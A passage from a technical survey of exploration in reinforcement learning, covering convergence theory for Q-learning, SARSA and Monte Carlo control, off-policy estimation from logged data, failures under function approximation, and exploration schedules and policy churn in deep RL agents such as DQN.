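where d(s) is the discounted frequency of state s under π. In the version for average reward, the stationary distribution replaces d. Changing the parameters also changes d, but the formula doesn't contain the derivative of d, so the agent can estimate the gradient from the states and actions it samples.

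The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient for one setting of the parameters at a time, so it holds at every step of training. But reusing data from an earlier policy can bias the agent's estimate of that gradient. Suppose there is one state, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad action gives 0, and a softmax policy takes the good action with probability p. The gradient with respect to the good action's parameter is p(1 − p), or 0.09 when p = 0.9. With data collected when p was 0.5, the agent's estimate averages only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The agent can correct this by multiplying each old sample by an importance weight, the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the good action. In a problem with several states, it also has to correct for how often the old policy visited each state.

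The theorem does not apply to an ε-greedy policy based on a table of estimates, because the policy changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

Proving that a whole algorithm converges is harder. Actor–critic methods update a policy by gradient steps while also estimating its value. According to Nanda and Chen, existing finite-time proofs for these methods require the policy to change much more slowly than the value estimates. The policy is then almost fixed while its value is being estimated.

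### Q-learning and SARSA in the limit

Q-learning's convergence theorem requires every state-action pair to be updated infinitely often with suitable step sizes, but the behaviour policy can change in any way that allows this. The update uses the maximum over next actions, so its target doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next. The agent's choice of action a in state s may depend on the whole history, but the next state still follows P(s′ | s, a). *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) uses the same fact in its analysis of noise for a related algorithm.

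SARSA's target does depend on the next action, so it needs a further argument. Singh and colleagues split the target into two parts:

r + γ Q(s′, a′) = [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ] + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ].

The first part is Q-learning's target. The second is never positive, and it is zero if a′ is greedy. In the earlier example, where the agent repaired a machine that was already sound, Q-learning's target was 6 and SARSA's was 2.5, so the second part was −3.5.

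Under a GLIE policy, the probability of a non-greedy action goes to zero, so the expected size of the second part does too, provided that the estimates stay bounded. To prove that they do, Singh and colleagues compare SARSA with two processes that update the same pairs in the same order. One is Q-learning, whose estimates are never lower than SARSA's. The other uses a minimum over next actions instead of a maximum, and its estimates are never higher than SARSA's. Both processes converge, so SARSA's estimates, which lie between theirs, stay bounded.

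The last step uses a general lemma about noisy updates. Let D be the largest current error in the table. Q-learning's target has an expected error of at most γD, because the discount factor shrinks errors in the next state's values. SARSA's target has an expected error of at most γD + c_t, where c_t is the expected size of the second part. Once c_t stays below some level c, the updates reduce the largest error whenever it exceeds c/(1 − γ). Since c_t goes to zero, this eventually holds for any positive c, however small, so the error goes to zero too. The step-size conditions make the random noise average out.

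When exploration continues on the machine with ε constant at 0.2, SARSA's limiting values differ from the optimal ones by up to 0.69. The second part has an expected size of at most 0.41, which bounds this error at 0.41/0.5, or about 0.81. At ε = 0.02, both the error and the bound are about ten times smaller.

Singh and colleagues also proved that SARSA converges under constant ε, even though the greedy action can keep changing during learning. The greedy action changes only when two actions' estimates cross, so the average of the estimates, weighted by the agent's action probabilities, changes gradually even though the probabilities jump. The update therefore remains a contraction, and the estimates converge to values that include the effect of exploration. They point out that this arrangement is odd because the step sizes must fall to zero, so the agent ends up exploring forever without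 being able to learn from what it finds.

### Bounds for a finite number of steps

Unlike limit theorems, finite-sample bounds show how long learning takes, and they depend much more heavily on the behaviour policy. A typical example is the single-trajectory bound in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026), which assumes a fixed behaviour policy and a geometric mixing rate.

The mixing rate matters because successive observations are correlated. An agent at one site now will probably be there at the next step, so ten observations in a row may contain little more information than one. Fast mixing limits how long this correlation lasts.

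The minimum share of steps matters because Q-learning updates only the pair that the agent has just visited. If the rarest pair has a long-run share of d_min, the guarantee for an average update with step size α is that it multiplies the largest error by at most

1 − α(1 − γ) d_min.

For the machine with ε = 0.2 and a correct ranking, the rarest state-action pair is running when worn, with a share of 1/30, so the factor is 1 − α/60. At ε = 0.02, the share is 1/300 and the factor is 1 − α/600.

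According to Nanda and Chen, most earlier finite-time analyses of changing policies assume that all the policies the agent might use mix at some common rate and give every state some common minimum share of the agent's time. This is reasonable if the agent returns to every state whatever it does, but not if it needs a chain of exploratory moves to reach some states, because their share can then go to zero with ε. The assumption also hides how much low exploration slows learning, because the constants in the resulting bounds do not show how learning time depends on ε.

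The finite-time results for SARSA also require the policy to respond only weakly to changes in the estimates. This excludes nearly greedy policies, so the results don't guarantee convergence to the optimal values.

### Nanda and Chen's bound

In October 2025, Nanda and Chen gave a finite-time bound for Q-learning with a changing policy under much weaker assumptions. The bound applies to their policy, which mixes a uniform draw with a softmax. In the main theorems, ε, the temperature τ and the step size α are constant. Each of the m actions has a probability of at least ε/m at every step.

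The assumption about the environment is that some policy makes the states irreducible, meaning that an agent following it can get from any state to any other. The agent need not use that policy. If one exists, every policy that gives all actions positive probability also makes the states irreducible, including every policy this agent uses. Nanda and Chen show that Q-learning can fail without the assumption, as in the earlier example of the scrapped machine.

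The proof allows the chain to be periodic. For example, an agent that strictly alternates between two states has a stationary distribution but never approaches it. The proof therefore uses a "lazy" version of the chain, which stays in its current state with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves as the original does. The lazy chain has the same stationary distribution and always converges to it. The agent's own behaviour doesn't change.

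The proof has to control the noise from correlated data while the policy changes. At each step k, Nanda and Chen take the current estimates and policy as fixed and define a function h_k that satisfies

noise at pair Y_k = h_k(Y_k) − E[ h_k(Y_{k+1}) ].

This is called a Poisson equation. Roughly, h_k adds up how far future updates would deviate from their long-run average if the agent started at a given pair. When we sum the noise over many steps, the h-terms from neighbouring steps mostly cancel, leaving random errors with mean zero and small terms that reflect how much the estimates and the policy changed between steps.

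The policy must therefore change only slightly when the estimates do. With constant ε and τ, the bound on the change in one step is 2α/(τ(1 − γ)). This bound grows without limit as τ approaches zero, so the proof does not cover pure ε-greedy.

Their first theorem bounds the largest error in the table, written ‖Q_k − Q\*‖:

E‖Q_k − Q\*‖² ≤ 3 ‖Q_0 − Q\*‖² (1 − αc)^k + noise terms.

The noise terms shrink with α but not with k, because a constant step size never averages the noise away completely. The constant c controls how quickly the initial error disappears:

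c = ½ (ε/m)^r × μ × δ × (1 − γ).

Here μ and δ measure how well the policy in the assumption connects the states, and r depends on how many steps it takes to get between them. If r = 3, dividing ε by 10 divides c by 1,000, so the guaranteed decay takes 1,000 times as long.

The theorem gives the exponent as r_b, the number of steps after which the lazy chain has probability at least δ of being in any given state, wherever it started. However, the exponent is r_b + 1 in the proof's bound on visit frequencies and in the value of c implied by the formula for the number of samples. The extra power makes sense because the agent has to reach a state and then take the right action there.

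Reaching an average error of ξ takes on the order of 1/ξ² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dependence on accuracy is the same as with a fixed policy, but the dependence on exploration is much worse. The leading term grows as (m/ε) to the power 4r_b + 2, so with r_b = 2, dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of steps needed for the guarantee by ten billion.

These are upper bounds, and learning can be far faster. In Nanda and Chen's simulation, 20 states form a ring, and only one of ten actions moves the agent to the next state. Moving earns 1 and staying earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the correct values are 100 for moving and 99 for staying. The estimates start at 90 for moving and 100 for staying, so an agent with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.1 initially moves about once in 100 steps. An agent that chooses uniformly moves once in ten steps. Both agents' estimates converged, and the uniform agent's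 converged faster.

The theorem gives almost no information about this problem. Some states are 19 moves apart, so r_b is at least 19 and c is below 10^−40. But while the agent prefers staying in every state, each state's "move" action has a share of ε/200, which is proportional to ε, not to ε^20. The bound is this loose because it also has to cover harder problems, such as the chains described earlier, where visits to the far end fall as a high power of ε.

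The second theorem is about the policy that the agent follows while learning. Before squaring and averaging, the bound on the shortfall in its Q-values is

2γ‖Q_k − Q\*‖/(1 − γ) + 2ε/(1 − γ)² + τ ln m/(1 − γ).

The first term falls as the estimates improve. The other two stay constant while ε and τ do, so the policy is only guaranteed to come within a certain distance of optimal. This bound can also be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is 200, the largest possible difference when rewards lie between −1 and 1. On the ring, an agent that has learned to move and still explores with ε = 0.01 wastes 0.9 per cent of its steps and loses only about 0.9 of a possible 100.

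Together, the two theorems imply that a high ε speeds up the learning of Q but leaves the agent with a worse policy, and a low ε does the reverse. Comparisons based only on errors in Q leave out the quality of the policy. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* finds that an agent acting on a softened greedy policy has a lower guaranteed coverage of the state-action pairs than one following a fixed, well-mixing policy. The paper adds that judging an algorithm by its accuracy on every pair favours the fixed policy and ignores the reward the agent collects while learning.

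### Bounds for fading exploration

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, extended this kind of analysis to exploration that fades to zero. They allow the mixing time to grow without limit and the contraction to weaken as the agent explores less. Their main rule is the same mixture of a uniform draw and a softmax, but ε and τ fall as powers of the step number. They prove that, with high probability, regret over N steps can be brought close to order N^(9/10), whereas algorithms that add bonuses for rarely tried actions achieve order √N.

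The paper describes the softmax as a technical device that leaves the behaviour effectively ε-greedy. This is doubtful for the schedules in its regret theorem, where τ falls more slowly than t^(−0.05). After a million steps, ε is still at least 0.25 and τ is still about 0.5 or higher (ignoring a constant offset in the schedule). If two actions then differ in value by 0.1, the softmax takes the worse one at least 45 per cent of the time. Neither this theorem nor Nanda and Chen's covers pure ε-greedy, the exploration rule that practitioners use most often.

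Singh, Chandak and colleagues also analyse Boltzmann Q-learning with temperature 1/(b ln t). The agent explores enough only if b is small, but the regret bound contains a term of order N^(1 − b × gap/2), where the gap is the smallest difference in value between an optimal and a suboptimal action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, b can be at most 0.0125. If the gap is 0.1, the exponent is then about 0.9994, so the bound is almost linear in N.

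In this Boltzmann result, the share of the rarest state-action pair falls no faster than the lowest probability of a single action. This holds in problems where the agent reaches every state without exploring. On a chain where reaching the last state takes k exploratory moves in a row, the share can fall as that probability to the power k + 1, so the same rates would not apply.

### Monte Carlo control

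Monte Carlo control estimates action values from the total discounted reward of complete episodes. After each episode, the agent updates its table of estimates and makes its policy greedy with respect to them. The algorithm is simple, but Oliviers and Vinnicombe say its long-run behaviour has been an open question for three decades.

With a fixed policy, the estimates would converge to that policy's action values. But when the greedy policy changes, the target jumps to the new policy's values, and as the estimates move toward them, yet another policy may become greedy. The contraction argument for Q-learning doesn't apply, because the target depends on the estimates only through which policy is greedy.

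Earlier proofs of convergence to the optimal values covered only problems with a feedforward structure, discount factors below 1/2, or updates that reach every state-action pair equally often. In June 2026, Oliviers and Vinnicombe weakened the last of these conditions. The agent must still update all actions within a state equally often, but it may update some states more often than others. Their example is chess, where choosing uniformly among all positions and moves is impossible because there are around 10^45 positions, but each position has only tens of legal moves.

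When there is no noise, equal updates prevent the agent from switching to a worse action. Suppose the greedy action has an estimate of 6 and another has 5.9, while their true values under the current policy are 5 and 4. If each update closes a tenth of the distance to the true value, the estimates become 5.9 and 5.71, and the greedy action stays ahead. If the other action is updated only a tenth as much, the estimates after two rounds are 5.81 and 5.86, and the agent switches to an action whose true value is lower by 1. With equal updates, an action can overtake the greedy one only if its true value is at least as high, so each change of policy is an improvement.

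Real episodes are noisy, so the agent can still switch to a worse policy by chance. Oliviers and Vinnicombe show that, late enough in training, each new policy has at least a fixed positive probability of leading to a better one, or of being kept forever if it is already optimal. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the agent eventually makes enough improvements in a row to reach an optimal policy and never leave it. The fixed probability can be extremely small, and the proof gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes.

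The theorem also requires each pair to have a fixed minimum probability of starting an episode, and the agent to update only the pair that started it. The agent acts greedily for the rest of the episode, so all exploration comes from the random starts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the common version in which the agent explores through ε-greedy episodes and ε falls over time.

Updating only the first pair of each episode wastes data, although it doesn't always slow learning. In a small example with γ = 0.5, the usual method of updating every pair on its first visit made 1.5 updates per episode on average. From one starting table, it needed 43 updates on average to settle on the optimal policy, whereas the method that updates only the first pair kept the optimal policy throughout. From another starting table, the two methods took almost equally long. The extra updates go disproportionately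 to greedy actions, which can make the policy switch back and forth.

Amortila and colleagues proved that the estimates in this kind of algorithm converge in distribution when step sizes are constant. Their proof also relies on a probabilistic form of policy improvement, because the contraction argument fails.

### Estimating values from the log

People often want to use a learner's data after training, for example to find out how good a rejected action was. Reducing exploration over time makes this harder, even if it helped the learner.

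Suppose an ε-greedy agent chooses between two arms and always prefers the first, so it takes the second with probability ε/2. To estimate the second arm's mean reward, an analyst can multiply each reward from it by the importance weight 2/ε, count every other step as zero, and average over all steps. The estimate is correct on average, but the weights grow as 1/ε. The table assumes that the second arm always gives a reward of 1, so all the error comes from the weights.

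| ε at step t | Tries of the second arm in a million steps | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.004 |
| 1/√t | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| 1/t | 7 | 1 |

With ε = 1/t, the standard error stays at 1 however long the agent runs, because each new step adds as much noise as the longer average removes. Estimates for sequences of actions are even noisier, because the weights multiply. If a policy requires five non-greedy actions in a row and ε is 0.1, an episode that follows it has a weight of 20^5, or 3.2 million.

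The ordinary average of the second arm's rewards would be exact in this example, but in general it is biased when earlier rewards affect later choices. Suppose an arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent tries it once, tries it a second time if it paid 1, and otherwise abandons it. The recorded average is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is 0.375, although the arm's true mean is 0.5. The average is too low because the agent stops after a low first reward but averages a high one with a second reward. Nie and colleagues proved in 2018 that this downward bias occurs under quite general conditions.

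Exploration reduces the bias. If the agent retries the arm with probability q after a 0, the expected average rises to 0.375 + 0.125q, which reaches the correct 0.5 only at q = 1. At q = 0.05, it is about 0.381. Importance weights remove the bias, but at q = 0.05 they produce an estimate of 10 in one run out of 80, even though the arm's reward never exceeds 1.

In 2021, Hadad and colleagues proposed a compromise that gives less weight to observations from steps on which the action was unlikely. This evens out the variance and, under suitable conditions, makes ordinary confidence intervals valid. The analyst still needs the probability each action had when the agent chose it, so the agent should log these probabilities along with the rewards. If exploration has stopped completely, no weighting can help, because the log contains no new data on the rejected actions.

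## Exploration with function approximation and deep networks

When a problem has too many states for a table, an agent can compute its estimates from a smaller set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In linear function approximation, each state-action pair has a list of features x(s, a), and its estimate is

Q(s, a) = w₁x₁(s, a) + w₂x₂(s, a) + ...

Q-learning then adjusts the weights instead of a single table entry:

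w ← w + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ] x(s, a).

This update also changes the estimate of every other pair that shares a feature with (s, a). Sharing features lets the agent generalise to states it has never visited, but it undermines the convergence guarantees that hold for tables.

### When the data decide the estimates

When Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, the policy affects how often it updates each entry, but not the target of each update. When state-action pairs share weights, improving the estimate for one pair can worsen it for another, and the pairs the agent visits most have the most influence on the weights.

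Suppose the agent has one weight for running the machine, whatever its state, and another for repairing it. To isolate the effect of the data, suppose also that the targets are already correct: 16 for running a sound machine, 6 for running a worn one, and 8 for repairing in either state. The estimate for running then settles at

16p + 6(1 − p),

where p is the share of runs that the agent makes on a sound machine. If ε is 0.2 and running ranks first, the machine is worn 9/11 of the time. This makes p equal to 2/11, and the estimate for running falls to 7.8. Repairing now looks better, so the agent switches to it. The machine is then nearly always sound, p rises to 18/19, and the estimate for running rises to 15.5, so the agent switches back. In a real learner the targets also depend on the shared weights, which can remove a cycle like this one or create others.

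Policy oscillation means the greedy policy keeps switching in this way. Chattering means the weights keep moving back and forth within a bounded region. The two often occur together, but the weights can converge to a point where two actions tie while the greedy policy keeps switching between them.

In 1996, Gordon described chattering in a problem with a single decision. The agent chooses U or L, which lead to different states, and then receives −2 if it chose U or −1 if it chose L. It has separate estimates for U and L but one shared estimate for the two later states, so it cannot record that U leads to a worse state. While the agent prefers U, the shared estimate falls towards −2. The estimate for U falls faster than the estimate for L because the agent updates it more often, so the agent comes to prefer L. The shared estimate then rises towards −1, and the estimates for U and L both approach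 it. The gap between them shrinks until random variation is enough to make U's estimate higher again.

Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) proves that SARSA's weights may keep moving but do not diverge, provided that the agent keeps its ε-greedy policy fixed within each episode and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. Under any one policy, the updates move the weights towards a limit specific to that policy. There are finitely many ε-greedy policies for a given ε, so the limits all lie in a bounded region, and the updates move the weights back towards this region whenever they get too far from it. Gordon considered the bound too loose to be a practical guarantee, and it doesn't show how good the policies in the region are.

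### Convergence to the worst policy

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, constructed three small problems in which shared weights mislead the agent in different ways. In each, the agent starts in state A and goes either left, through B and D, or right, through C and E. Going right earns a total of 2 and going left earns 0. The agent uses one weight for the values of B and E and another for C and D. It fits these weights to its current policy as accurately as possible, then goes towards whichever of B and C has the higher estimated value.

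B is always worth 0 and C is always worth 2. Only the values of D and E differ between the problems.

| Value of D | Value of E | Estimates of B and C after going left | Estimates of B and C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches forever |
| −1 | −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Keeps its initial direction |
| −1 | 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends up going left |

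An agent that always goes left never visits C, so its estimate for C is the value of D. Likewise, an agent that always goes right never visits B, so its estimate for B is the value of E. Each agent's estimates are exact for the states it visits, but it chooses its direction by comparing one of them with the estimate for a state it does not visit.

Exploration helps only in the middle problem. Let ρ be the probability of going right. In the first problem, the estimates are 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C, so an ε-greedy agent keeps switching for any ε below 1. In the last, they are 3ρ and 3ρ − 1, so left looks better by exactly 1 at every exploration rate. In the middle problem, they are −ρ and 3ρ − 1, so right looks better whenever ρ is above 1/4. An agent that prefers left goes right with probability ε/2, so it switches to right, the better path, if ε is above 1/2. If ε starts at 1 and falls slowly,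 the agent settles on right. If ε is 0.1 from the start, an agent that begins by preferring left never switches.

Young and Sutton also ran Q-learning and two actor–critic methods on these problems, 30 times each. All three consistently converged to the worse policy in the last problem. In the first problem, Q-learning, with ε = 0.05, oscillated. The actor–critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right, which was possible because their policies change smoothly.

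They then tested small neural networks, with ε = 0.1 and a slightly different representation of the states. Networks with four hidden units eventually performed well on all three problems. With only two hidden units, 23 of 30 runs on the last problem favoured the worse policy and the other seven oscillated, though all 30 runs on the middle problem eventually found the better path. A larger network can therefore remove the difficulty in problems this small, but even a big network may be unable to represent every value accurately in a large problem.

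Policy gradient methods that use complete returns, without an estimated value function, avoid these failures. They follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, so the best policy they can represent is always a fixed point. They can still stop at a local optimum, and their gradient estimates are noisier.

### Three endings from one starting point

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, explain oscillation and convergence to bad policies with a single method. They divide the space of possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the ε-greedy policy is constant and the expected update has the linear form

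b − Aw,

where the vector b and the matrix A depend on the region's policy. The update moves the weights towards the point where this expression is zero, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside its own region, the weights can settle there. If it lies elsewhere, the weights may cross a boundary, at which point the policy changes and the update jumps to a new direction.

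Ordinary differential equations cannot describe learning at such a jump in the expected update. Suppose the expected update to a single weight is −1 when the weight is positive and +1 otherwise. With shrinking step sizes, the weight converges to zero, even though the expected update is never zero. A differential inclusion handles this by allowing a set of directions at each point. At a jump, the set contains every weighted average of the directions on either side, so in this example it includes zero.

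With two or more weights, the updates on both sides of a boundary may point towards it. The weights then slide along the boundary, in what Gopalan and Thoppe call a sliding mode, and converge to a point where some average of the two directions is zero. Even there, tiny movements across the boundary keep switching the greedy policy.

Their main example has two states, two actions, two weights, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. One of the features is the true optimal Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) represent it exactly. They ran a linear version of DQN three times from the same starting weights, whose greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal values, one converged to a suboptimal policy, and one ended up oscillating between two suboptimal policies. Their analysis finds two landmarks and one sliding mode where the weights can settle, which correspond to the three outcomes. Random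 variation in the data determines which a run reaches.

In another two-state problem, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, every run of Q-learning approaches the same landmark, whose greedy policy is the worst of the four deterministic policies. Neither problem requires a long chain of exploratory moves, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so too little exploration does not explain these results.

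When the estimates are stored in a table, Gopalan and Thoppe's method gives the known result that Q-learning converges to the optimal values. The direction of the update still jumps when the greedy policy changes, but every possible direction reduces the largest error in the table, which is no longer guaranteed when the estimates share weights.

The analysis assumes that each update uses a state drawn from the stationary distribution of the current policy. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023) object in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* that such samples are hard to obtain because the policy changes at every step. The theorem also assumes a condition on A that keeps the weights bounded. This condition holds for SARSA but can fail for Q-learning.

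Researchers disagree about whether shrinking the step sizes stops chattering. Zhang and colleagues repeat Gordon's claim that it only slows the chattering down. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that the weights in Gordon's example converge to a point that varies between runs, although the greedy policy may keep switching. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) reports experiments in which chattering eventually stopped as the step sizes fell. Those experiments used a softmax policy, so they do not show whether the same happens with ε-greedy.

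### Smoother policies

A policy whose action probabilities change gradually avoids the jumps that occur under ε-greedy when a different action becomes the highest-valued. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in an action's probability per unit change in the estimates or weights. ε-greedy has no such constant because of its jumps. For a policy that draws uniformly with probability ε and otherwise from a softmax with temperature τ, Zhang and colleagues use (1 − ε)/τ as the constant.

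SARSA with linear function approximation has at least one fixed point if its policy rule is continuous. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro showed in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) that it also converges to a fixed point if the rule's Lipschitz constant is small enough. But a small constant requires a high temperature, which makes the policy close to uniform. With two actions, estimates between −1 and 1, and a temperature of 20, no action can have a probability above 0.525. Policies used in practice are often far greedier. Zhang and colleagues cite a robot controller from 1994 whose temperature fell from 0.05 to 0.01, which raises the constant from 20 to 100.

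Melo and colleagues add that ε and the temperature must fall slowly to zero for SARSA to approximate the optimal values. But as the temperature approaches zero, the policy's Lipschitz constant grows without limit and eventually exceeds what their convergence condition allows. Tabular SARSA can still converge while becoming greedy in the limit, but with shared weights the same schedule can remove the convergence guarantee.

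Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows larger Lipschitz constants. If the product of the constant and the largest reward is small enough, SARSA's weights converge to a bounded region around a fixed point, at a known rate. Their version of SARSA resets the weights to the edge of a large ball whenever they leave it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the region can be large, and that the theorem does not show whether the policies in it are good.

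They reran Gordon's example with ε = 0.1 and a constant step size of 0.01. The weights chattered at a temperature of 0.01, but the chattering stopped when all the rewards were divided by ten. For a softmax, dividing the rewards by ten is equivalent to raising the temperature tenfold, so this is further evidence that smoother policies are more stable. Each curve comes from a single run.

For Q-learning, there was long a more basic concern that the weights could grow without limit. In Baird's counterexample of 1995, they do so even though the behaviour policy is fixed. In 2024, Meyn proved that they stay bounded if the behaviour policy is a suitable mixture of a uniform draw and a softmax. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, showed how fast the weights approach the bounded set. The softmax in both results has an inverse temperature of

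κ₀ / ‖w‖

when the size of the weights, ‖w‖, is at least 1, and κ₀ otherwise. If all the weights double, the estimates double too, but the inverse temperature halves and the policy stays the same. The agent therefore cannot become greedier merely because its weights are growing.

The theorem requires ε to be small enough and κ₀ large enough that the agent stays close to the greedy policy that Q-learning evaluates. Extra exploration usually makes tabular learning more reliable, but with shared weights it can make learning less stable by filling the data with states and actions that the greedy policy rarely produces.

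*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conjectures that other smooth rules would also work if they scale with the weights in this way. The guarantees are still much weaker for linear approximation than for tables. Liu and colleagues prove that a table of estimates converges to the optimal values under a similar policy, but with linear approximation they prove only that the weights approach a bounded set. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026), in its summary of the theory, likewise lists a bounded set as the result for Q-learning, and a unique fixed point for SARSA only when the policy is smooth enough.

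### Schedules in deep reinforcement learning

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) describes the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaced the linear function with a neural network and learned to play Atari games from the screen. Its ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of 50 million training steps, then stays at 0.1 for the remaining 98 per cent. Because ε never falls below 0.1, the schedule does not satisfy GLIE.

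Decreasing ε linearly is simple, but there is little evidence that it works best. Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, compared several schedules on CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. An inverse schedule gave the highest average reward, ahead of linear and logarithmic schedules, and they suggest that ε should fall faster than linearly. But they report that results differed substantially between runs, and the inverse schedule did very badly when they changed how the agent selects past experience for training. The study shows how sensitive DQN is to its settings, but CartPole is a single easy task, so the ranking of schedules may not hold for others.

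Later agents used many copies of the policy at once, which removes the need to choose a single ε. In Ape-X, which Horgan and colleagues introduced in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), hundreds of actors play separate copies of a game and send their experience to one learner. With N actors numbered from 0, actor i always uses

ε_i = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1)).

The actors' ε values run from 0.4 down to about 0.0007, with an average of about 0.06. About a fifth of the actors explore more than DQN does after its first million steps, while half have an ε below 0.017. The most exploratory actors keep trying unusual actions near the start of the game. The greedier ones get further, so they supply data on later situations. The mix of exploration rates stays the same throughout training.

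Agent57, which Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns which kind of exploration to use. It has 32 settings, each combining a discount factor with a weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Each actor uses a bandit algorithm to pick a setting for each episode, with the game score as the reward. The rewards drift here too, but because of the agent's own learning. A setting that is useful early in training may be wasteful later, so the bandit uses only recent episodes.

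*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) varies how long each exploratory choice lasts, rather than how often the agent explores. With probability ε, the agent picks a random action and a random duration n, and repeats the action for n steps. The probability of a duration n is proportional to n^(−μ), typically with μ = 2, so most repetitions are short but some are very long.

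On the earlier ten-move chain, ordinary ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 succeeds about once in 10^13 episodes. An agent that repeats exploratory actions for random durations starts a repetition on the first step with probability 0.1, picks right with probability 0.5, and continues for at least ten steps with probability 0.064, so it succeeds about once in 310 episodes. This advantage disappears if the agent has to alternate between two actions to make progress, because long repetitions of one action then don't help.

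### Replay buffers

DQN stores the last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. It updates its network every four steps, so a full buffer contains data from about 250,000 successive versions of the policy.

The data in the buffer follow a mixture of these policies. If policy i accounts for d_i(s) of the stored visits to state s, the expected share of action a among all stored visits to s is

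μ(a | s) = Σ d_i(s) π_i(a | s) / Σ d_i(s), summing over the stored policies i.

Suppose half of a buffer for the machine comes from a policy that repairs a worn machine with probability 0.9, and half from one that repairs it with probability 0.1. The second policy spends more time in the worn state and so contributes more of the visits to it. As a result, the mixture repairs a worn machine with probability 0.33 rather than the simple average of 0.5.

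The mixture of policies in the replay buffer changes far more slowly than the agent's current policy, because each new step replaces only one stored step in a million. The mixture therefore lags behind the exploration schedule. When DQN's ε first reaches 0.1, the average ε in the buffer is still about 0.55, and it takes another million steps to fall to 0.1. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can use this old data, but one-step SARSA would need a correction because the next action in the buffer came from an old policy.

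Replay does not remove the failures of function approximation, since Gopalan and Thoppe's three runs and Young and Sutton's networks all used it. However, the three runs had a buffer of only ten steps, so they do not show how a buffer of a million would behave. PQN, a Q-learning agent that Gallici and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no replay buffer. It collects fresh data from many copies of the environment in parallel and still explores with ε-greedy.

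### The exploration rate during evaluation

Researchers usually test a trained agent with a different ε from the one it used in training. Mnih and colleagues tested DQN at ε = 0.05. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver tested a tuned version of their agent at 0.001.

The value of ε used during evaluation can greatly affect the score. Suppose a game has 100 critical moments at which only one of four actions avoids losing, and the agent's greedy action is always correct. At ε = 0.05, the agent picks a wrong action at each moment with probability 0.0375 and gets through all 100 only about 2 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.001, it succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless they were evaluated with the same ε.

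Setting ε to zero creates a different problem: many Atari games are nearly deterministic, so a greedy agent may do well by repeating one memorised sequence of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) recommended putting the randomness in the game rather than in the agent's policy. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. Every agent then faces the same disturbance, whatever its exploration rule.

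### Policy churn

In deep networks, the greedy policy changes so quickly that it can provide much of the exploration by itself. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often a single update changed the greedy action in states from the replay buffer. They tested two Atari agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, which differ in their networks, optimisers and numbers of actors. The greedy action changed in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and 6 per cent for R2D2.

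When each update changes the greedy action in about 10 per cent of states, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in each state a million times on average. Even after performance on Pong had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5 per cent of greedy actions, so most of these changes cannot be improvements. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure was about one.

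To find out whether churn contributes to exploration, they trained DoubleDQN in four ways, with three runs of each on every game:

| Network that chooses the actions | ε after the initial decline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.01 | Baseline |
| Latest | 0 | Good performance in many games |
| Older copy | 0.01 | Sometimes worse |
| Older copy | 0 | Often collapses |

The older copy refreshes only every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates, so the agent's behaviour changes much less often. When the latest network chooses the actions, ε = 0.01 randomises only 1 per cent of steps, while each update changes the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states. This helps to explain why removing ε often does little harm. However, all four versions kept DQN's usual decline in ε during the first 2 per cent of training, so the DoubleDQN results do not show that an agent can do without random actions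 from the start.

The agents have far more churn than they need for exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that refreshing the acting network about once every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit, though more frequent refreshes helped more in some games.

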